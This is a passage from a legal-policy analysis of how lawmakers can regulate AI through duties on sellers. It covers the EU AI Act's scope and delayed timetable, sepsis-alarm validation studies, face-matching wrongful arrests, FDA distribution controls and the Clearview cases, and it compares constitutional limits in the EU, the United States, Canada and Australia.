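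Judges cannot easily repair this, because Article 2(3) expressly mentions sales as well as use. They could read "exclusively" or "national security" strictly, and according to Verfassungsblog, a future ruling could bring the Act back into line with the case law. Verfassungsblog also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work and comes under the Act. The Union could bring suppliers under the Act with an ordinary amendment, but regulating the intelligence agencies' own work would probably require a new treaty, ratified by all 27 member states.

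### Can a member state add its own rules on use?

When the Union harmonises a subject completely, member states may no longer pass stricter rules on it. Lawyers call this maximum harmonisation, which works much like pre-emption in the United States. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the AI Act might have this effect on nearly all software.

They began with a mismatch in the draft, which claimed to harmonise the marketing and use of all AI systems, very broadly defined, but imposed duties on only a few of them. A state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of an ordinary, low-risk system before sale would have to rely on narrow treaty exceptions and get the Commission's approval. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the sale of many products that the Union itself imposed no duties on.

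They thought it was unclear whether the draft AI Act left states free to add their own rules on the use of AI. In *Philip Morris* (2016), tobacco companies argued that a Union directive on cigarette packs was illegal because it let states add requirements such as plain packaging. The Court rejected this, holding that the directive harmonised only certain aspects of packaging. But that directive had wording to support this reading, and the draft AI Act had none that covered its whole scope. France might therefore have had to drop its rules requiring public bodies to disclose information about their algorithms.

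Even if the Act left use to the states, companies could still challenge a state's limits on use as barriers to trade. The Court treats a limit on using a product as a barrier if it seriously reduces demand for the product, and the state must then justify the limit. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which the Union regulates, and all others, which states could hardly regulate.

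The final Act answers some of this. It contains several exceptions that let states keep or add rules:

- Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Recital 9 adds that the Act should not affect national labour law.
- Articles 5 and 26 allow stricter limits on identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Police may do this live in public places only if national law permits it.
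- Article 26 preserves other national duties on deployers of high-risk systems.
- Article 50 preserves national transparency duties on deployers, which probably saves the French rules.

A national limit on how people use an ordinary chatbot fits none of these exceptions, unless the users are employers. Because the drafters listed exceptions, a company can argue that the states may not make any others. An Italian law may raise the question. Since October 2025, it has allowed lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only to support their own work, and has required them to tell their clients about it. The duty to tell clients looks safe under Article 50. The limit on use is harder to defend because much of the software concerned is not high-risk, although the law also provides that courts should interpret it in line with the AI Act.

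Recent scholarship leans toward the 2021 view. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (Common Market Law Review, 2026) calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" whose main effect is probably to displace national rules. The Act occupies nearly the whole field but imposes duties on only a fraction of it. The article does not treat this as a mistake, because the Act was meant to prevent 27 different regimes. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* likewise describes harmonisation as preventing national restrictions. If they are right, the Union already has something like the moratorium that the US Senate rejected, though with real obligations for the riskiest systems.

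The Court could still read the Act more narrowly, as it did with the rules on cigarette packs. Either way, general laws that happen to affect AI are probably safe, such as a rule that every ward must have a nurse on duty at night. A health ministry that distrusts chatbots can also decline to buy them for its own hospitals.

### Later dates for deployers

The Act took effect in stages, and in July 2026 the Union postponed the most important one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amending regulation appeared in the Union's official journal on July 24. The timetable is now as follows:

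| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first banned practices, such as inferring employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on sellers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to label deepfakes and to tell people they are talking to a machine |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on "nudification", and machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems |
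| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Standards mostly concern sellers, but the delay covers a whole block of the Act, including the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27. Those duties therefore do not yet bind any hospital or police force.

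Some deployers may never owe the duties in Article 26. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus extends this exemption to new units of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alarm in 2029 and owe none of these duties if the maker first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design since. This gives sellers a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, which is undesirable for medical software.

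The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to almost every deployer. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### The nudification ban

The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, which caused an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, responded by adding two practices to the Act's list of bans: making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and making child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December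 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The same ban covers both sale and use, but with a different test for each. A seller breaks it by supplying a system intended to produce such material. A seller also breaks it by supplying a system without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce the material without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the material, whether or not the system itself was lawful. A photographer who retouches wedding portraits with a poorly safeguarded image editor does not break the ban, although the editor's seller may. If the photographer bypasses a well-protected editor's safeguards to make a fake nude image of a guest, the photographer breaks the ban, but the seller probably does not.

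The Act's rules on use have a large gap because they don't bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes. They probably don't cover a teenager who makes nude pictures of a classmate at home. National criminal law has to deal with that conduct, and a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalize publicly sharing such pictures, at least where it is likely to cause serious harm. For private users, the Act therefore works through the seller's safeguards, much as it would if the Union had no power over users.

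The fines are the Act's highest, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises sellers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, along with deployers in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers, but in late November 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times.

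## Testing, design limits and instructions before sale

National legislatures can usually make a seller test its product, build limits into it and tell the buyer how to use it, whatever the limits on their power over users. How much these requirements help a patient or a suspect depends on how much effect they still have after the sale. Sepsis alarms are a good first example because researchers have repeatedly checked one widely sold product against real patients' records.

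### Testing against an intended purpose

A seller can't test software for every possible use, so product safety laws let it specify an intended use. The AI Act calls this the intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the seller describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For example, if an alarm's intended purpose were to warn nurses about sepsis in adults on general wards, the seller would have to show that it does that.

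The Act's other duties on sellers of high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, build on this statement. The seller must identify the risks of the intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The training and test data must suit the people, and where relevant the places, the system is intended for. Before sale, the seller must test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance. A conformity assessment then checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The seller does this assessment itself for most systems in Annex III, such as hiring software, while an independent body assesses many medical devices, probably including sepsis alarms.

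Canada also gives sellers a lot of discretion. In *Regulating the Safety of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva, Flood and colleagues (2022) point out that companies initially choose their own risk class, and that only makers of higher-risk devices must submit evidence from studies. No public record shows how closely Health Canada reviews these choices. Da Silva and colleagues also object to the lighter treatment of software that only supports a professional's judgment. Drug makers must test their products rigorously even though a doctor has to prescribe them.

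### What happened to Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

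The Michigan researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts rarely gave doctors useful new information.

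Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. By that standard, a model does well if it predicts what doctors are about to notice. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

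So a duty to test would not have solved the problem alone, because Epic had tested its model and had a metric for success. Somebody other than the seller also needed to decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Technical standards can settle questions like these.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, consistent with Epic's own figures, and it performed better than the old version at every site. With the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

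That is a large improvement, but results still varied widely between sites. The score threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that period. The study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

Customers may also keep using worse software after a better version is released. In August 2025 Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version in real time, while more than 100 still used the original.

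### The same alarm in two hospitals

A hospital can't predict from test results alone, even honestly reported ones, how many of its sepsis alarms will be false, because that depends partly on how common sepsis is among its own patients.

Test results usually include sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm goes off, and specificity, the share of other patients for whom it stays silent. Suppose a seller has correctly measured 60 per cent sensitivity and 88 per cent specificity, and two hospitals buy the alarm. Each admits 10,000 patients, but 7 per cent develop sepsis at the first and 2 per cent at the second, which is about the range Wong and colleagues found across the four health systems they studied.

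| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| True alarms (60 per cent of them) | 420 | 120 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alarms (12 per cent of them) | 1,116 | 1,176 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 73 per cent | 91 per cent |

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (rate × sensitivity) ÷ (rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity))

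Although both hospitals run identical software, staff at the second would get almost ten false alarms for every real one, compared with fewer than three at the first. After a few weeks, staff at the second might well stop checking the alarms.

Specificity also varies between hospitals. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the lowest sepsis rate in the study, but specificity there was 96 per cent, so a fifth of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital would have to run the model on its own patients to learn its figures.

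How researchers count alarms also matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version at three hospitals around Boston without tuning it or showing staff the scores. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62 per cent of cases, and 14.5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one. For those figures, the researchers counted each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, they found about 24 false alarms for each true one.

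Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to interrupt staff less often, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered. A seller could study the effect of silencing before sale, but the hospital decides whether to silence alerts and for how long.

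### Testing with the people who will use it

Sellers can also miss how people interact with their software. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine these were happening at home. Participants named the conditions that might be involved and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

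The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

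The transcripts suggest that information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

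The usual pre-sale tests would not have revealed this. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about topics where their human users scored below 20. Simulated patients, played by another model, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do.

The study is limited because its participants weren't ill and all three models are now well behind the best available, which may be better at asking follow-up questions. But an exam doesn't test conversation, however good the model is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks built on ready-written cases skip the stage where a doctor questions the patient to find out what the problem is. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history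 agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with real users before anyone offers these tools to the public. A legislature could require sellers to do this. Such testing would be much closer to actual use, but it would still show only how typical users behave.

### How many hospitals test for themselves

Most of the sepsis researchers advise hospitals to check the software locally. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71 per cent of the hospitals that used predictive AI said they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 57 per cent said they had tested them for bias. The figures in the previous year's survey were 61 and 44 per cent, according to Healthcare Dive.

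Testing has become more common, but the hospitals with the least money and staff do it least. In 2024, 76 per cent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, so "tested" could mean anything from a proper study to a brief check of a spreadsheet.

Hospitals are also adopting software that is harder to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital can compare sepsis scores with what later happened to its patients, but to check a drafted note, someone has to listen to the recording.

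A law could make local testing easier by requiring every seller to offer a mode in which the model runs silently in the background, along with tools for comparing its scores with outcomes. The Boston hospitals could test Epic's model safely because it ran this way. Such a duty would help an independent hospital with a two-person IT department more than a large university hospital, but the seller could not make either one run the test.

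### Hazards in the product and in the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that sellers can't make a model safe on its own. A model can't distinguish a marketing department's persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the difference lies in how the sender uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly downstream of the model, for example in email filters.

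The sepsis studies partly support them, since the same software produced very different shares of false alarms in different hospitals. But Wong and colleagues also kept the setting the same and changed the product, running the old and new versions on the same patients at each of the four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92, so the new model at its worst site did about as well as the old one at its best. Local tuning probably explains part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the untuned model in Boston reached 0.86 by a similar method.

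Face matching also has hazards that come with the product. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on the same collections of photographs. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, while some showed much smaller gaps. A police force can't fix this fault by training its officers, but it can buy an algorithm with smaller gaps if someone has published the comparison.

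Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for general models and deliberate misuse. When software is built for one job, the seller's tests can find faults that will appear wherever it is used, and a legislature with no power over hospitals can require those tests. But someone at each hospital has to measure the share of false alarms there.

### Limits built into the product

A seller can build a decision into its software, so that hospital or police staff comply by using the product. The simplest design limit is a lock. Epic advised against relying on its second model in the first hour without a blood count, an instruction that works only if a tired doctor remembers it. A lock would instead withhold the score until the blood count arrived.

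Locks can be crude, though. In Thai clinics, Google tried out software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The software sensibly rejected images that were too poor to grade, to avoid bad readings, but in its first months these made up about a fifth of the photographs nurses took, often because of poor lighting. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist who might have told them nothing was wrong, a problem that a laboratory test would not have shown.

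Sellers can also restrict what a product shows. Face-matching software gives each candidate a similarity score, and the operator or seller can hide candidates below a threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80 per cent, to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that it recommended at least 95 per cent for police work, but the product didn't enforce that figure. If Amazon had fixed the threshold for police accounts, its recommendation would have applied to every search they ran.

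The AI Act sets a review requirement for high-risk systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. The seller's oversight measures must ensure that nobody acts on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule regulates police behaviour through a duty on the seller, so a lawmaker without power over the police could copy it. However, EU or national law may waive it for policing and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The software can also only check that two officers clicked "confirm", and cannot make the second officer look at the photographs.

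Logging lets a defence lawyer or regulator reconstruct what happened, but it prevents nothing at the time. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the logs of biometric systems must show when each search took place, which database it used, which image led to a match and who verified the result. Logs have little effect if nobody reads them, although officers may be more careful if they know the logs exist.

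Whether a deployer can switch off a limit depends mostly on who runs the software:

- If the seller hosts the product, it can enforce a limit for as long as it wants to. The customer would have to persuade the seller or buy something else.
- If the limit is a setting, such as an alert threshold or a mute button, the customer's administrator can change it. Sellers often need to allow this, because a threshold that suits Emory would miss a lot of patients at Michigan.
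- If the software runs on the customer's own machines, a skilled programmer may be able to remove the limit. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the seller's duties, including the assessment. That should deter a hospital with a legal department, at least from changes that regulators could discover.

Deployers can also get around a design limit without altering the tool. If a face-matching tool requires a second reviewer, a detective can email the photograph to a colleague in another force whose tool does not.

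A seller may also remove its own design limit. For years the drone maker DJI blocked its drones from taking off in restricted areas, such as those near airports. In January 2025 it replaced the block for American customers with a warning that pilots can dismiss, which turned a design limit into an instruction. DJI was free to do this because US law had not required the block. A legal duty would have kept it in place.

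### Instructions and the people who never read them

The AI Act requires sellers to state in their instructions the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, its performance for particular groups where relevant, and the human oversight it needs. Good instructions help buyers. For example, a hospital that knows an alarm's sensitivity and specificity can put its own sepsis rate into the formula above and estimate its false alarms before signing a contract. It couldn't do this with only an AUC, which was the main figure in Epic's early claims.

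The person who reads the instructions is often someone in purchasing, not the nurse or detective who uses the system. Outside the EU there is usually no direct penalty for ignoring them, and in the United States doctors may generally use a device for purposes its maker never tested.

Police use of face matching is the clearest example of how weak a warning can be. Vendors and police departments commonly describe a match as an investigative lead, which officers should confirm with other evidence before arresting anyone. A face search always looks for the most similar faces in a database, so it can return a convincing stranger even when the suspect isn't in the database at all. Some officers have treated the lead as an answer:

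- Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect. The authorities later cleared him, and he has joined an ACLU lawsuit. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts his arrest among more than a dozen in recent years that involved face matching.
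- In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, and she spent months in jail. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).
- Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky on suspicion of check fraud after a false match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

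Lawsuits like these don't show how often warnings fail. Officers who follow the warning and drop a false lead don't end up in court, and a dozen or so known cases may be few compared with the number of searches. The software also wasn't the only thing that went wrong. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated one wrongful arrest and concluded that the justice system had failed an innocent person at nearly every step.

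Osorio's case is the most informative about instructions. His complaint says the Florence Police Department's own policy allowed police to use face matches as leads but not to establish a suspect's identity. A detective who would ignore his own employer's rule is unlikely to follow a vendor's manual. The detective in the case, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing.

A law can give a seller's instructions more force by requiring deployers to follow them. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, so a seller's instruction to "confirm every match with independent evidence" in effect becomes a rule for the police. The Act itself also prohibits police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face from taking a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the result. A legislature without power over the police could not impose either rule.

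In the United States, the Constitution may fill some of this gap. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution does not let police arrest someone based solely on an AI system's conclusion. This is an early ruling by a single district court, but it rests on the Fourth Amendment, which binds state and local police directly, regardless of what Congress can order them to do. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

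Meredith also found good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Even if a seller printed "investigative lead only" on every match report, by choice or because a legislature required it, the detective would still choose what to put in the warrant application.

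## Conditions on who may buy and for what use

A lawmaker can forbid a seller to supply a product until the buyer meets some condition, such as training its staff or promising not to use the product in a particular way. Short of a ban, this is the strongest duty a lawmaker can put on a seller. The lawmaker places no duty on the buyer, but the buyer has to meet the condition to get the product. The condition applies while the seller can still withhold the product, whereas a warning on a match report reaches a detective only after his police force has the software.

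### Prescribers whom the FDA does not license

American drug law has the most developed conditions on who may buy a product and for what use. The FDA approves drugs, while the states license the doctors who prescribe them. A few useful drugs are so dangerous that the FDA would not want them on sale if doctors could prescribe them in the ordinary way. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, but it also treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and a painful complication of leprosy.

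When the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998, the maker had to control its distribution closely. Congress gave the agency a general power of this kind in 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2017) explains that the FDA can require a maker to adopt a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" (REMS), which does more than the drug's label. Some of these programmes only inform patients and doctors. The stricter ones restrict sale and distribution through "elements to assure safe use", which the U.S. Code sets out in section 355-1 of title 21. The FDA can make the maker ensure that:

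- doctors who prescribe the drug have particular training or a special certification;
- pharmacies and clinics that dispense it have a certification too;
- patients receive it only in certain places, such as hospitals;
- patients show that they can take it safely, for example with a laboratory result;
- someone monitors each patient;
- each patient joins a registry.

The thalidomide programme uses several of these conditions. A doctor must enrol with the maker and sign a form accepting the conditions. A patient who could become pregnant needs a recent negative pregnancy test. The doctor then obtains an authorisation number for the prescription. A certified pharmacy must confirm the number before dispensing the drug, and can supply at most four weeks' worth.

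The maker certifies doctors whom the FDA has no power to license. A doctor who skips the counselling breaks a promise to the company, which can remove the doctor from its list. The FDA deals with the company, and can seek fines if the company supplies the drug outside the programme.

Conditions on a drug's sale can, in effect, regulate how clinics care for their patients. Some patients become heavily sedated or delirious after an injection of Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting antipsychotic, so the FDA allowed its maker to supply it only to clinics that agreed to watch each patient for at least three hours afterwards.

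Certified doctors don't always keep their promises, however. Some fentanyl products that dissolve in the mouth can kill a patient who is not already used to opioids, so doctors had to pass a test on this point before they could prescribe them. In 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University looked at the programme's own reports and found that between a third and just over half of the patients were not used to opioids. The FDA then changed the programme so that doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with each prescription. The thalidomide programme had required evidence with every prescription from the start, which seems a better design than testing the doctor once.

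Frequent checks can also put patients at risk. Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can dangerously reduce their white blood cells, so pharmacies had to see blood results before dispensing it. In November 2021 the programme's new computer system worked so badly that the FDA stopped enforcing some of the requirements, because suddenly stopping the drug is also dangerous. The FDA abolished the programme in 2025.

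How well the approach would transfer to AI depends on how tightly the seller controls supply. Patients can get thalidomide only from pharmacies on the maker's list, and they need a new supply every month. A company that hosts its software has similar control, but one that gives customers a copy to run on their own machines may get only one chance to impose a condition.

The FDA can already restrict the sale or use of a medical device to people with specific training, or to certain facilities, if the device would not otherwise be safe and effective. It could perhaps use this power to stop a company from activating a sepsis alarm in a hospital that had not tested the alarm on its own patients.

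### A ban on one use

In 2020 the FDA tried to ban one use of a device that would stay on sale for others. The device gives electric shocks through the skin to discourage behaviour such as smoking or nail biting. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts used such devices on residents with severe self-injurious or aggressive behaviour. The FDA concluded that the shocks posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury only in this use, and banned the devices for it. *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, 2022) notes that the agency had banned medical devices only twice before, and never for a particular use.

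The centre and its patients' guardians challenged the ban in the D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, which struck it down by two votes to one. Under Section 396 of the same title, the FDA's powers must not limit or interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer any "legally marketed" device for any condition. Because the shock devices remained legal for smokers, the majority held that the FDA was regulating the practice of medicine when it told doctors not to use them to treat self-injury.

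The decision left the FDA with blunter options. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the majority accepted that the agency could have declined to approve the device. It also pointed out that states traditionally regulate medicine and that Massachusetts was very active in supervising the centre. Chief Judge Srinivasan, dissenting, thought it "eminently reasonable" to let the agency ban only the dangerous use. His position was the better policy, because a total ban would also have taken the device away from smokers without improving safety.

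In December 2022 Congress amended the FDA's statute so that the agency can ban a device for one or more intended uses. Under the amendment, a device is not legally marketed when it is intended for a banned use. The FDA proposed its ban again in March 2024. An ordinary amendment was enough because the Constitution had never been the obstacle. The majority mentioned the states' traditional role only as a reason to read section 396 broadly. Section 396 also covers only devices, which helps explain how drug programmes had been able to regulate so much of doctors' work.

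If a program that reads X-rays proved dangerous for children but useful for adults, the FDA could now ban it for children alone. The agency would still have to show an unreasonable and substantial risk, or substantial deception. The power also covers only devices, and a general chatbot may not count as one. Canada's Parliament would have more trouble copying the amendment that gave the FDA this power, at least for uses that are merely unwise, because Canada's constitution limits its authority over them.

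### Clearview in Illinois and Canada

A seller can also accept a condition to settle a lawsuit. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. It exempts state and local government bodies, and their contractors while working for them. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and several community groups sued Clearview AI for scanning Illinois residents' faces without consent. Clearview could argue the exemption protected its work for the police.

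The two sides settled, and on May 11 the judge signed a *Consent Order* (2022) that bars Clearview for five years from giving state and local agencies in Illinois, including police departments, paid or free access to its app. The order also covers the agencies' individual employees, and it bars sales to private companies in the state even where the biometric act would allow them. The *Settlement Agreement* extends the ban to contractors working for the agencies. The term the ACLU regards as central permanently bars Clearview from opening its faceprint database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

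The plaintiffs therefore restricted police access through a statute that exempts the police. The order gives officers no new duties and did not require a vote by the legislature. But it binds only Clearview, so Illinois police can buy face matching from another company, and Clearview can sell to them again in May 2027 unless something else prevents it.

Canadian regulators based their case against Clearview on how it had made its product. In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded that the company had unlawfully collected photographs of Canadians from the internet without their consent. Clearview, which had withdrawn from Canada the previous summer, rejected the findings. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners ordered it to stop offering its service in their provinces, stop collecting images of people there and delete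 those it had.

Clearview argued that the provinces had no authority over an American company. The Supreme Court of British Columbia disagreed in December 2024. In May 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench also accepted the province's authority, but found that Alberta's consent rules restricted freedom of expression too much because they would also cover ordinary search engines. A province can regulate a foreign seller that uses its residents' data, but it has to draft the law with some care.

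The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, had been a customer. In June 2021 the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by obtaining personal information from a company that had collected it unlawfully. The RCMP did not accept that it had to check whether its supplier obeyed the law.

These rulings are easier to defend than a rule about police work, because the seller's own conduct was unlawful whatever the police did with the results. For the same reason, they don't affect a company that searches only lawfully held arrest photographs, even though a detective can arrest the wrong person just as easily with its software.

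### One rule in four systems

A lawmaker who wanted to prevent such arrests might prohibit anyone from supplying face-matching software to a police force that has not agreed to treat a match only as a lead. Although this rule binds sellers, the required promise is about how the police investigate, so judges could fairly suspect that the rule is really meant to regulate use. Whether that matters depends on the constitution.

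In Canada the rule would be weak as a law about trade, because it applies only to police customers and only because of what they do with the results. However, Parliament has more power over how police work than over how hospitals do. Provinces and cities run most police forces, but the constitution gives Parliament power over "procedure in criminal matters", and the federal Criminal Code already determines when officers nationwide may arrest someone, tap a phone or take a DNA sample. Parliament could therefore probably forbid arrests based on a match alone, without involving the seller.

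Canada's Parliament could probably add the supply condition to such a law as well. The Criminal Code already makes it an offence to sell equipment designed for secretly intercepting private conversations, with exceptions for the police and licensed dealers. A promise about criminal investigations would fit this pattern, but one that also covered searches for missing people would look more like managing the police, which is a provincial matter.

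A federal version of the rule would probably be valid in the United States. A police force that refused to sign could not buy the software, but no federal law would order its officers to do anything. An opponent could compare the rule to the forced choice in *New York*, but Congress could not have imposed either of those options alone. Here Congress could impose one of the options, doing without the software, because it can keep a product off the interstate market. The rule would be more vulnerable if federal officials could sue a force for breaking its promise, since the promise would then work much like a federal order to state officers.

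A state could apply the rule to its own police, although it would be simpler to give them the order directly. It could not safely apply the rule to the FBI, because states may not regulate federal operations.

Australia's corporations power would cover nearly every seller, so the difficulty there is the limit that *Melbourne Corporation* places on federal laws that single out the states. The face-matching rule is milder than the banking law in that case, because any police force could get the software by signing a promise, without federal consent. But the rule singles out the police, nearly all of whom work for a state or territory. Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring a similar promise from every customer. A supermarket, for example, would have to agree not to detain a shopper on the strength of a match.

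The European Union doesn't need the rule, because the AI Act will itself bind the police on this point from December 2027. If France still barred sellers from supplying a force that hadn't signed, a company could object that the Act already harmonises the conditions for selling these systems. France would face less legal risk if it regulated its own police instead, because the Act expressly lets member states pass stricter laws on using face matching to search recorded footage.

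Small changes to the rule would affect its chances:

| Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Private customers must make a similar promise | Helps most in Australia, where the rule would no longer single out the states |
| Federal officials can sue a force that breaks its promise | Hurts in the United States and Australia |
| The promise covers only criminal investigations | Helps in Canada |
| The seller must check the force's training instead of asking for a promise | Looks more like product safety, but may amount to dictating how a force trains its staff in Canada and Australia |

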